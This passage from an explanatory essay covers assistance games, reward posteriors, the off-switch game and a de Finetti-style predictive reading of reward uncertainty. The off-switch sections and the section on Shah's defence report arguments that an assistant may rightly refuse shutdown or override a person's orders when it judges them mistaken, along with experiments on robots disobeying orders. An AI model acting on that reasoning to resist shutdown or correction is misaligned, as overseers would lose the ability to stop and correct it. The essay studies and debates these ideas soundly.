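# Reading an AI assistant's reward posterior as a forecast of human responses

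## Assistance games and the question of what a reward posterior is about

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI agent working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Researchers took up the model because designers usually build an agent by writing down an objective for it to pursue, and this fails when they write down the wrong one. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for every bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. In an assistance game, nobody writes the objective down. The agent starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and revises it as it observes what she does. The revised distribution is the agent's reward posterior.

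Fern and colleagues described an early version of assistance games in 2014, in which the person is part of the environment and the agent guesses her hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player too, which gives her a reason to teach. Their title was the original name for assistance games. It contrasts with plain inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. An agent that simply adopted the reward it inferred would go wrong. For example, a robot that sees someone head for the coffee every morning should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee itself.

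### The game

The full definition has these parts:

- a set of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the person and another set for the agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that, for each θ, assigns a number to every combination of state and actions;
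- a prior, meaning a starting probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later reward count for less.

The game begins with a draw of the first state and θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the agent does not. At each step, both act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the reward is shared, the agent gains by learning about θ and the person gains by teaching the agent about it, so nobody has to add either aim separately.

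θ can be anything that fixes the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game inside a version of Minecraft where θ is the complete plan of a house, block by block, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Their assistant uses a neural network that predicts both the rewards and the person's next actions, and it plans with the two together. With a simulated person, it cut the building actions she needed from about 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71 to 80 percent.

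In the original definition, θ stays the same throughout, and the agent's strategy can depend only on the states and actions so far. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both conditions. It lets θ change from round to round, on a schedule fixed before play begins, and lets the assistant see the reward after each round. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for this version. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

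### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a small example about office supplies. θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person cares about paperclips relative to staples. A batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth

θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*.

The person moves first and can make two items. With paperclips listed first, her options are (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2). The robot watches and then makes a much bigger batch, either (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90), which ends the game.

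The mixed batch holds 100 items and the others only 90 each, so it is the safe choice for a robot that knows little. Reward here is linear in θ, so the robot's expected reward depends on its belief only through *m*, the mean of θ.

| The robot makes | Expected reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90*m* | *m* is above 5/9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9 |
| 90 staples | 90(1 − *m*) | *m* is below 4/9 |

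The thresholds come from setting 90*m* and 90(1 − *m*) equal to 50. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ equally likely and knows that the person makes (0,2) when θ is below 1/3, (2,0) when it is above 2/3, and (1,1) in between. If she makes two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It then expects 90 staples to be worth 75, the mixed batch 50, and 90 paperclips 15.

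The robot needs only the mean of its belief about the reward because it moves last. If more evidence might arrive, the spread of that belief matters too, since a very unsure agent may do better to wait or ask.

### How the agent learns

Real people do not choose by neat cut-offs, and an agent that assumed they did would draw absurd conclusions from a single slip. Most work therefore treats the person as Boltzmann-rational: she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value,

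P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice under θ).

Worse options are less likely but never impossible. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses a best option approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several justifications for the formula, including that it is the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that fits certain constraints taken from observed behaviour. The paper also criticises the formula as a poor description of people, whose mistakes are often systematic. Loss aversion and framing effects, for example, shift choices in predictable ways.

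Bayes' rule then does the updating. The agent multiplies its prior probability for each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have done what she did, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice | θ).

Suppose now that θ in the paperclip game is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds, and that β is 1. The person makes two paperclips. Someone with θ = 0.8 would do that 54 percent of the time, and someone with θ = 0.2 only 16 percent, so the robot's probability for 0.8 rises from 50 to 77 percent. The mean of θ is now 0.66, above the 5/9 threshold, and the robot makes 90 paperclips. If the robot had assumed that her choices were much noisier, with β below about 0.31, the mean would have stayed under the threshold and the robot would have made 50 of each. The posterior depends on the assumed link between θ and behaviour as much as on the behaviour.

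In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the person's demonstrations to be. The robot lost the least reward from not knowing θ when β was intermediate. This is because a robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, but if it expects optimal behaviour, it cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that would produce the same path.

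Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ, so the agent doesn't need to remember the game's entire history. This holds because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. The two-player game therefore reduces to a single-player problem with a hidden component, known as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an optimal player needs to remember only its belief about the hidden part. Under these strategies, the person's past actions can affect the agent's behaviour in a given state only through the reward posterior. The proof assumes that the two players can coordinate their strategies perfectly beforehand, which real people and machines cannot.

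Coordination matters because a person who knows that the robot is watching has reason to act differently. Alone, she would make two of whichever item she prefers, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half. Suppose the robot expects her to act as she would alone, and her θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, and the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes a mixed batch worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation for other values of θ shows that (1,1) is her better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and she also makes this choice in the optimal equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed. A robot that knows she is teaching should therefore infer from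 (1,1) only that θ is near one half.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case where the wrong assumption on this point can keep a person from getting the shape she wants. The person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot assumes that the person builds as though she were alone, a block at the side can raise its probability for the first shape from *b* to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), however rational it takes her to be. When *b* starts below one third, that limit is below one half, and the robot completes the second shape whatever she does. If the robot instead expects her to choose with its reaction in mind, it can treat the same block as a signal, and the limit no longer applies.

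### What the agent is uncertain about

All of this treats θ as a quantity whose value the person knows and the agent is trying to learn. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes of the principal's "true, unobserved, intended goal". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the person as knowing her goal, which the system must learn by interacting with her. On this reading, the posterior is a belief about a fact, like a belief about somebody's height. A 77 percent probability that θ is 0.8 is a 77 percent probability that she values a paperclip four times as much as a staple.

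Some writers doubt that such a quantity exists. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that assistance games assume a utility function and then estimate it, and that this assumption is a normative commitment no amount of behavioural data can support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic facts to be discovered. The essay *value learning in the absence of ground truth* starts from how much values shift with context. Leaving a party early, for example, is usually fine, but usually not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. Another essay, *Learning values, or defining them?*, recommends setting aside the "true" reward, which may not exist, and asking whether the learning procedure is a good definition of human values.

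This doubt has an older, more general form in philosophy. According to expressivism, calling a thing good expresses an attitude towards it, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares this to booing, which expresses dislike without stating it. Uncertainty about value then becomes hard to explain. A person who is 70 percent sure of rain is 70 percent sure that something is the case. If "mercy matters more than justice" only expresses an attitude, it is unclear what being 70 percent sure of it would consist in. It can't be a weaker attitude, because the attitude's strength already reflects how much the matter counts. Michael Smith argued this in 2002 on the grounds that value judgements vary in certainty, importance and stability, while desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. Expressivists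 have replied, and the dispute is still open. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, analyses "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty, then looks for an expressivist account of that uncertainty. Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2021), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, judge that the attempts so far have failed. *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story* (2022) proposes modelling moral uncertainty on decisions with several competing objectives.

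The robot's uncertainty is easier to make sense of than the person's, up to a point. Even an expressivist can agree that a person's having a certain attitude is an ordinary fact, and a robot can be unsure of it as it can of any other fact. This is harder to apply when θ has to specify more than the person's attitudes settle, which may include an exact trade-off she has never considered or a verdict on a situation nobody has yet been in. She may also say that she could be wrong about what matters, but the basic game can't represent that possibility because it assumes she observes θ.

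Her responses don't raise this difficulty. A response is any observable act in which she makes a choice or rates, approves, corrects or stops the agent. Everyone can check whether she makes two staples tomorrow or presses the stop button, and expressivists and their opponents agree on what it means to be 70 percent sure that she will. Someone who doubts that value judgements describe facts, but wants to keep a working method of inference, therefore has a reason to restate the posterior as a forecast, a probability distribution over responses not yet seen. The Boltzmann formula makes this look feasible because it already turns every value of θ into probabilities of choices.

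This leaves three views. On the literal reading, the posterior expresses uncertainty about a reward the person really has. The predictive reading treats it as only a compact way of stating forecasts of her responses, much as the statistician Bruno de Finetti treated parameters as devices for predicting observable events. The third view uses no posterior over rewards. An approval-directed agent instead takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest. In the earlier example, the robot's mean for θ was 0.66. On the literal reading, this is its best estimate of how much the person cares about paperclips, and on the predictive reading it is shorthand for what she is likely to choose and accept. An approval-directed robot doesn't need this number, because it simply picks whichever of the three batches it expects her to rate highest. If her ratings follow her reward, she gets 90 paperclips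 in every case, so the example is too simple to distinguish the views.

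## The view that the posterior is about a reward the person really has

On the literal reading, a person's behaviour is evidence of a reward she really has. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, who helped introduce cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, writes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about those preferences. He describes the machine as uncertain about the "true objective".

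Laidlaw and colleagues rely on the same distinction between reward and behaviour when they argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. An assistant can sometimes fool people into approving of unhelpful work, but in an assistance game this doesn't raise its score, because the score depends on the person's real reward and not on her feedback.

Hadfield-Menell is less definite about what θ is. In his interview with AXRP, he offered two interpretations. θ might be something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a fixed standard for what people would want a system to do overall. Its link to behaviour could then be very complicated, and the person could not plausibly know it from the start. Or θ might be closer to how the person feels on a given day, which her behaviour reflects more directly but which changes. Neither interpretation fully fits the basic game, where the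 person knows θ and it never changes.

In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that she knows θ. In their model, the person learns her own reward by trying things, while the robot sees what she tries but not how much reward she gets. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. Her first order reveals little about which drink she prefers, and a robot that took it as her preference might keep serving her the wrong one. On the literal reading, there is already a fact about which drink would suit her before her behavior reflects it. Chan and colleagues also found that people who do better alone do not always do better with help. Someone can gain more from the robot by making choices that show what she has experienced so far.

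### What a hidden reward adds to a record of behaviour

A robot that ignored rewards and copied what the person does would also copy her mistakes. The person in the earlier example values a paperclip four times as much as a staple (θ = 0.8, with β at 1). According to the Boltzmann formula, she makes two paperclips 54 percent of the time, one of each 30 percent of the time and two staples 16 percent of the time. A robot that chose among its three large batches with the same frequencies would earn an average reward of about 57. A robot that knew θ would treat her staples as mistakes, make 90 paperclips every time and earn 72.

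Here the robot could also earn 72 by copying only her most common choice. This copying fails when the most common choice is a mistake. Suppose someone means to be asleep by eleven but is up until one most nights. She also sets a bedtime alarm and keeps her phone charger in the kitchen. If the robot assumes that she values rest but gives too much weight to the next half-hour, it can explain both the late nights and the alarm, and it might help by dimming the lights at half past ten. If it went by the late nights alone, it would put on another episode. Hadfield-Menell makes a similar complaint about Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

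A robot that infers a hidden reward can tell a person's errors from her preferences only if it also assumes something about how people err. In a 2020 interview with AXRP, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that choosing perfectly for one reward looks exactly like choosing as badly as possible for its opposite. He said that a learner that starts with no further assumptions and only tries to match human behaviour ends up with nonsense. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next. She may be looking forward to ice cream, or the pattern may trigger a tic that she dislikes and cannot stop. Observation can establish that the pattern causes the behaviour, but he thinks that telling the goal from the tic takes a further assumption about what matters to her. Someone who holds the literal reading can accept this and still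 maintain that there is a fact about whether the behaviour is a tic, even if the robot cannot discover it.

Rewards also carry over to situations where the person has never acted. If a robot has learned that a woman likes coffee, it has to find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it doesn't have to relearn that she likes coffee. She couldn't give it the same guidance by listing the right action for every case, because nobody can think of every case in advance. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the assistant sometimes makes walls one block too tall. When the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the others. On houses that weren't in its training, this assistant built about 27 percent of the structure alongside a simulated person, compared with 7 percent for the best version of a standard reinforcement learning method. The house plan exists in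 this game because the experimenters put it there. The result is therefore good evidence that inferring a hidden goal helps when there is one, but much weaker evidence that people's wider values take this form.

A robot that has inferred what someone wants may get it more efficiently than she does. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot watching a person find her way through a maze. If the robot works out which squares she is trying to reach, it can improve on her route.

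### The off-switch game

The literal reading also supplies an argument that an uncertain robot would let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective usually has reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off switch enabled.

In their game, the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

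- act at once, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action if *U* is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring to her therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0:

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)].

Without deferring, the robot can expect at most the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* or 0, its average is never below E[*U*] or 0. So deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

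Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice approves if she would like the hotel, which has a 60 percent chance and makes the stay worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because her refusal prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

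This works only if Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, might turn the robot off, and the robot stays on with probability *p* whatever the value of *U*. Waiting is then worth *p* × E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot has a reason to let Alice switch it off only because her decision to do so is evidence about *U*.

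### How confidence and error reduce the gain

Rob gains less from asking if it is already fairly sure of the answer, or if Alice sometimes answers wrongly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief and any rate of error. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, however much is at stake. If she were always wrong, she would refuse every good hotel and accept every bad one, and deferring would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. With error rate ε, it is worth

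(1 − ε) × 18 + ε × (−8) = 18 − 26ε.

This falls to 10, the value of booking outright, when ε is about 31 percent. The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Defer to an Alice who never errs | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 20% |
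| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The first three ranges have the same midpoint, so only Rob's uncertainty changes. In the last range, which is Neth's, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If she errs even 2 percent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth points out that this is true at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough.

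Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had instead treated the person as Boltzmann-rational, so that she errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot).

S is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, so it measures how well her decision tracks the action's value. The last term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of *U* has a variance of zero, so nothing offsets that loss and it defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a defect. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

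Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't fix the problem either. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy signal of the person's preference and varied how much uncertainty it kept afterwards. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

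Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. Rob never expects to lose by hearing Alice's answer if it can still choose freely afterwards. With a 2 percent error rate in the last row of the table, it would listen and then book regardless of her answer. Even listening depends on Rob maximising expected utility and being certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that real systems will meet either condition. He also argues that the game brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because whether Rob defers to a fallible Alice depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right as a reward function.

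### Signalling and options that people cannot compare

In the original game, the robot's belief about *U* is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the robot learn it first. The person sends a message containing some of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. From these, the robot estimates her utility for every amount and its uncertainty about each estimate. It then makes a new recipe, sticks to the one she knows, or defers. The person is boundedly rational and, much as under the Boltzmann formula, errs mostly when the options have nearly equal utility for her.

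The earlier conclusions still hold. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a person who makes no errors. If she does make errors, a robot without uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if deferring has the higher expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only a single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. With each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, it deferred in some cases, at fairly similar rates, even though two of the methods were approximate.

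Asking may also lower the person's reward. If it does, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it already has the answer. In the hotel example, Rob should book without asking if the question would lower Alice's reward by more than 8, or by more than 0.5 when Rob is 90 percent sure.

All of this assumes that Alice can rank any two options, but she may be unable to rank a quiet hotel by the sea against a lively one in town. Benavoli and colleagues model one version of this by supposing that she can't distinguish between options whose utilities are too close, so she selects both. Deferring then has two possible values, and the robot needs a rule for comparing them with the value of acting. Under a cautious rule it defers only if the lower value is good enough, and under a permissive rule it defers if the higher one is. Alice's utilities don't determine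 which rule is right, so the designer has to choose.

They also consider a person with several utilities at once, perhaps one for comfort and one for price. Similar results hold when one option is better on all of them, but otherwise the robot is left undecided. Allowing several utilities partly answers an objection from Spizzirri, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there is no true utility function, and being unsure which one a person has does not allow for the possibility that she has none. A model with several utilities drops the single scale but still assumes that each utility is a definite quantity for the robot to learn, so it only weakens the literal reading.

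In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot treats the reversal as an error. The more error it expects, the less reason it has to defer to her. Companies that train language models often put people in this position by asking which of two answers is better without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of value from finishing a task could outweigh it.

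### Shah's defence of the assistant that refuses

Shah is not troubled by the result that an assistant may refuse to be switched off. If an angry toddler wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler do not kill themselves. Similarly, an assistant with a correct model of a person might see that her order to shut down was a mistake and that obeying it would harm her. Shah regards assistance games as a mathematical description of what people want from an assistant that does not specify how to build one.

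Shah gives a similar answer to the worry that an assistant eventually learns all it can and then pursues a fixed reward. People fear fixed rewards because the right one must contain so much information that they expect to get it wrong. An assistant that knew this would have strong reason to keep learning before committing to one. He imagines an assistant with billions of years to improve the universe. It could well spend a thousand years, at most a millionth of that time, learning a single bit of information about the reward if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the outcome.

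The defence applies to an assistant whose set of possible rewards includes the right one and whose model of how behaviour reflects reward is exactly correct. Shah grants that nobody knows how to specify either, and that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour could lead to a slightly wrong reward, which might be enough for catastrophe. The last row of the hotel table shows that a small change in this model can change what an assistant does, since Rob asks Alice if it puts her error rate at 1 percent but not if it puts the rate at 2 percent.

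In his AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described an experiment on what happens when the set of possible rewards is wrong. In each round, a simulated person tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot may obey or do something else. When the robot knew about every feature of the actions that mattered to her, it did better by weighing her orders than by always obeying them. Extra, irrelevant features did little harm because it learned to ignore them. But when it lacked enough of the features she cared about, it could become confidently wrong and might disobey in the first round. The robot takes an order that makes sense only in terms of a missing feature for a mistake, so it may override what she really wants. Hadfield-Menell concludes that a robot should weigh orders only where its designers have good reason to think they have found the relevant features, as they might for a self-driving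 car. Otherwise, it should simply obey for a long initial period.

Shah doubts that a small error in the model would often be fatal, because there is a great deal of evidence that people do not want to be murdered. One reply is that actions are poor evidence about distant futures. Hardly anyone tries to bring about a utopia, so a robot that assumed people were roughly rational might conclude that they don't much want one. Shah answers that a realistic assistant would also learn from what people tell it, which can include which futures would be terrible. But he agrees that there is less room for this kind of error if nobody can switch the assistant off.

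## The view that the posterior is a device for forecasting responses

The predictive reading keeps the robot's calculations but drops the claim that they describe a real reward. The idea comes from statistics. A statistician estimates a coin's bias from the results of tosses, but nobody ever sees the bias itself. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated the bias as a convenient way of organising expectations about tosses.

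### Probabilities for observable events only

De Finetti's best-known slogan was "Probability does not exist". Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains that a probability describes somebody's beliefs about the world and is not a property of the world itself. We can still measure such beliefs. One method gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the probability she announces and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is always lowest when she announces the probability she believes. If she thinks rain has a 2/3 chance, for example, she expects a penalty of about 0.22 for announcing 2/3 and about 0.28 for announcing 0.9.

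This works only for events that eventually get settled, and nobody can settle a bet on the exact bias of a coin. According to Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, de Finetti's approach therefore gives a parameter a probability only as an intermediate step between past events and the probabilities of future ones.

But Bayesian statisticians routinely put a prior on the coin's bias, update it and get sensible answers. De Finetti needed to explain why this works if the bias is a fiction, and he started from a judgement about the tosses alone. A sequence is exchangeable for a forecaster if the probability she gives it doesn't depend on the order of the events. For three tosses, she gives 011, 101 and 110 the same probability. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, gives a case where assuming exchangeability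 would be a mistake. A footballer practising penalties is more likely to miss three and then score two than to score two and then miss three, because practice helps.

Exchangeable events can be dependent, which lets the forecaster learn from earlier tosses. If she thought the tosses were independent with a known chance of heads, a hundred heads in a row would not change her forecast for the next toss. Exchangeability also simplifies the description of her beliefs. Poirier notes that an arbitrary set of beliefs about *n* yes/no events takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to write down, while an exchangeable set takes *n*. For ten events, that is 10 numbers instead of 1,023.

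### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster regards an endless sequence of yes/no events as exchangeable, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. De Finetti proved that her probability for any particular run of *n* results containing *s* ones must have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dQ(θ),

where Q is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. This is exactly what someone would write who believed that nature had drawn a hidden chance θ from Q and then tossed a coin with that chance over and over. De Finetti's forecaster assumed nothing of the sort. She only judged that order was irrelevant, and the prior came out as a conclusion.

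The proof in Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* shows where θ comes from. In a very long run of N events, order is irrelevant to the forecaster, so the first *n* events are like *n* balls drawn without replacement from a bag of N balls, some marked 1 and the rest 0. When N is huge, removing a few balls hardly changes the mix, so the draws are effectively independent, each with a chance of being a 1 equal to the proportion of ones in the bag. In the limit, that proportion is θ, the long-run frequency of ones, and Q is the forecaster's opinion about what θ will be.

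The same holds once she has seen some results. Her posterior for θ after *m* events is her forecast of the frequency of ones among all the later events:

posterior probability that θ ≤ t = lim P(fraction of ones in the next *k* events ≤ t | first *m* events), as *k* grows without limit.

Her probability that the very next event is a one is the mean of this posterior, as Serafino shows.

For a coin, then, anything the posterior expresses can also be expressed as a forecast about tosses. This is slightly awkward, since nobody will observe an infinite sequence either. The limit is an idealisation of a long finite run. Poirier also points out that the theorem commits the forecaster only to *believing* that the frequency will converge, and the actual frequency might not.

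### Starting from the forecasts

The American statistician Seymour Geisser spent much of his career trying to persuade colleagues to care less about parameters. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2008), he calls them "artifacts of our minds" and says they are real only as the limit of a statistic when the number of observations goes to infinity. He preferred prediction because the predicted event either happens or doesn't, so the forecaster can find out whether she was right. He and Mervyn Stone independently invented cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it. Philip Dawid, a British statistician, had a related idea called prequential statistics, which judges a method by how well it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones.

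Geisser and Dawid wanted forecasts for their own sake. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, use them to recover the posterior. They argue that uncertainty about a parameter is really uncertainty about missing data, since anyone who had the whole population could simply compute the parameter. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Forecast the next observation from the data so far, and draw a value at random from that forecast.
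2. Add this value to the data as if it were real, and update the forecast.
3. Carry on until the dataset is very large, and compute the quantity of interest from it.
4. Start again from the real data and repeat many times. The spread of the answers measures the uncertainty.

If the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model, the answers are distributed according to the ordinary posterior. This follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. The posterior mean is a martingale, which means its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. Simulated data therefore don't shift the estimate on average, and the estimate settles on some limit in each simulated history. In one example, Fong and colleagues generated ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84. They then ran many simulations, each adding 1,000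 simulated observations to the original ten. The final means varied almost exactly as the posterior does, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

After deriving the posterior from forecasts, Fong and colleagues drop the prior. A statistician can instead pick any forecasting rule that satisfies a martingale condition (today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts) and run the same four steps. They call the result a martingale posterior. The simplest rule forecasts that the next observation will repeat one of the past ones, each with equal probability. The martingale condition is weaker than exchangeability, so a rule can meet it without being exchangeable.

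Many popular prediction algorithms violate even the weaker condition. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, therefore let the forecasts drift a little. At step *n*, the expected change in the probability of any event can be as large as ξₙ, provided the expected total of all the ξₙ is finite. Their theorem allows a drift of 1/*n*² but not 1/*n*. They prove that such a sequence behaves more and more like an exchangeable one, so the four steps still make sense. Their examples include kernel estimators, which forecast by smoothing the past data, and an online version of the random forest.

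These results are relevant to AI agents because a neural network trained to predict what people do has no explicit prior. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, apply de Finetti's view to such networks. They imagine software that interviews a patient about her mental health. The traditional approach would define a hidden mental state and a prior over it. Ye and Namkoong would instead have the network repeatedly generate answers to the questions not yet asked. If the answers vary a lot between runs, the software's uncertainty about her condition is still high. They call this observation tautological and credit de Finetti with it. The networks they study are sensitive to order by default, so they tried several ways to remove that sensitivity. The most effective was to change which earlier items the network can use for each prediction.

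### The speed of light and the bias of a penny

Some parameters seem to be more than devices. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Vovk brings up the speed of light. A physical theory may depend on it before anyone has measured it, and it is odd to call it a summary of somebody's expectations. Dawid answers that extrinsic parameters, such as the speed of light or the distance to the sun, have a meaning outside the model and can appear in many models, while intrinsic parameters, such as the variance of a distribution, are just part of one model's description. Statisticians disagree about which kind some parameters are. Many would say that the bias of a penny really exists, but de Finetti would call it intrinsic.

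A person's reward is a similar borderline case. Those who hold the literal reading have some justification for treating it as extrinsic, because the same liking for coffee is supposed to explain what a woman does in her own kitchen, in a café and in a kitchen she has never seen. But while physicists can measure the speed of light by methods that have little in common and get results that agree, the evidence for a reward consists almost entirely of the person's responses, which are what the posterior forecasts on the predictive reading.

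A predictivist can accept that scientific parameters are useful and even meaningful. Fortini and Petrone grant that unobservable parameters can be interpretable and that inferring them is a central problem, but they hold that prediction comes first. Christensen put it more bluntly to Geisser, who agreed that what people take to be understanding helps them build models, and that the real test is whether the models predict correctly. This is a good argument for judging a claim about θ by its forecasts, but a weaker one for saying that there is no θ, since a claim about something real would also have to pass the test.

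The objection is harder to answer when the parameter is causal, meaning that it describes what would happen if somebody intervened. The predictivist can say that this is also a forecast, for instance of what the woman would drink if the café ran out of coffee. But her past orders support this forecast only if her choices under the new conditions resemble the old ones in some relevant way. Exchangeability of the old choices doesn't establish that, so the forecaster has to judge it separately.

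### Translating the reward posterior

None of these statisticians applies the argument to reward posteriors, and the hidden quantity in Ye and Namkoong's example is a patient's condition. The argument below extends their work to assistance games, which requires one assumption that de Finetti's theorem does not provide.

In the paperclip game, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot should make 90 paperclips if the mean of its belief about θ is above 5/9. Here θ is a reward, but in the theorem it was a frequency, and nothing yet connects the two. To connect them, we assume that the person makes items one at a time and that each is a paperclip with probability θ. Someone who values paperclips at 0.8 and staples at 0.2 then makes a paperclip four times out of five.

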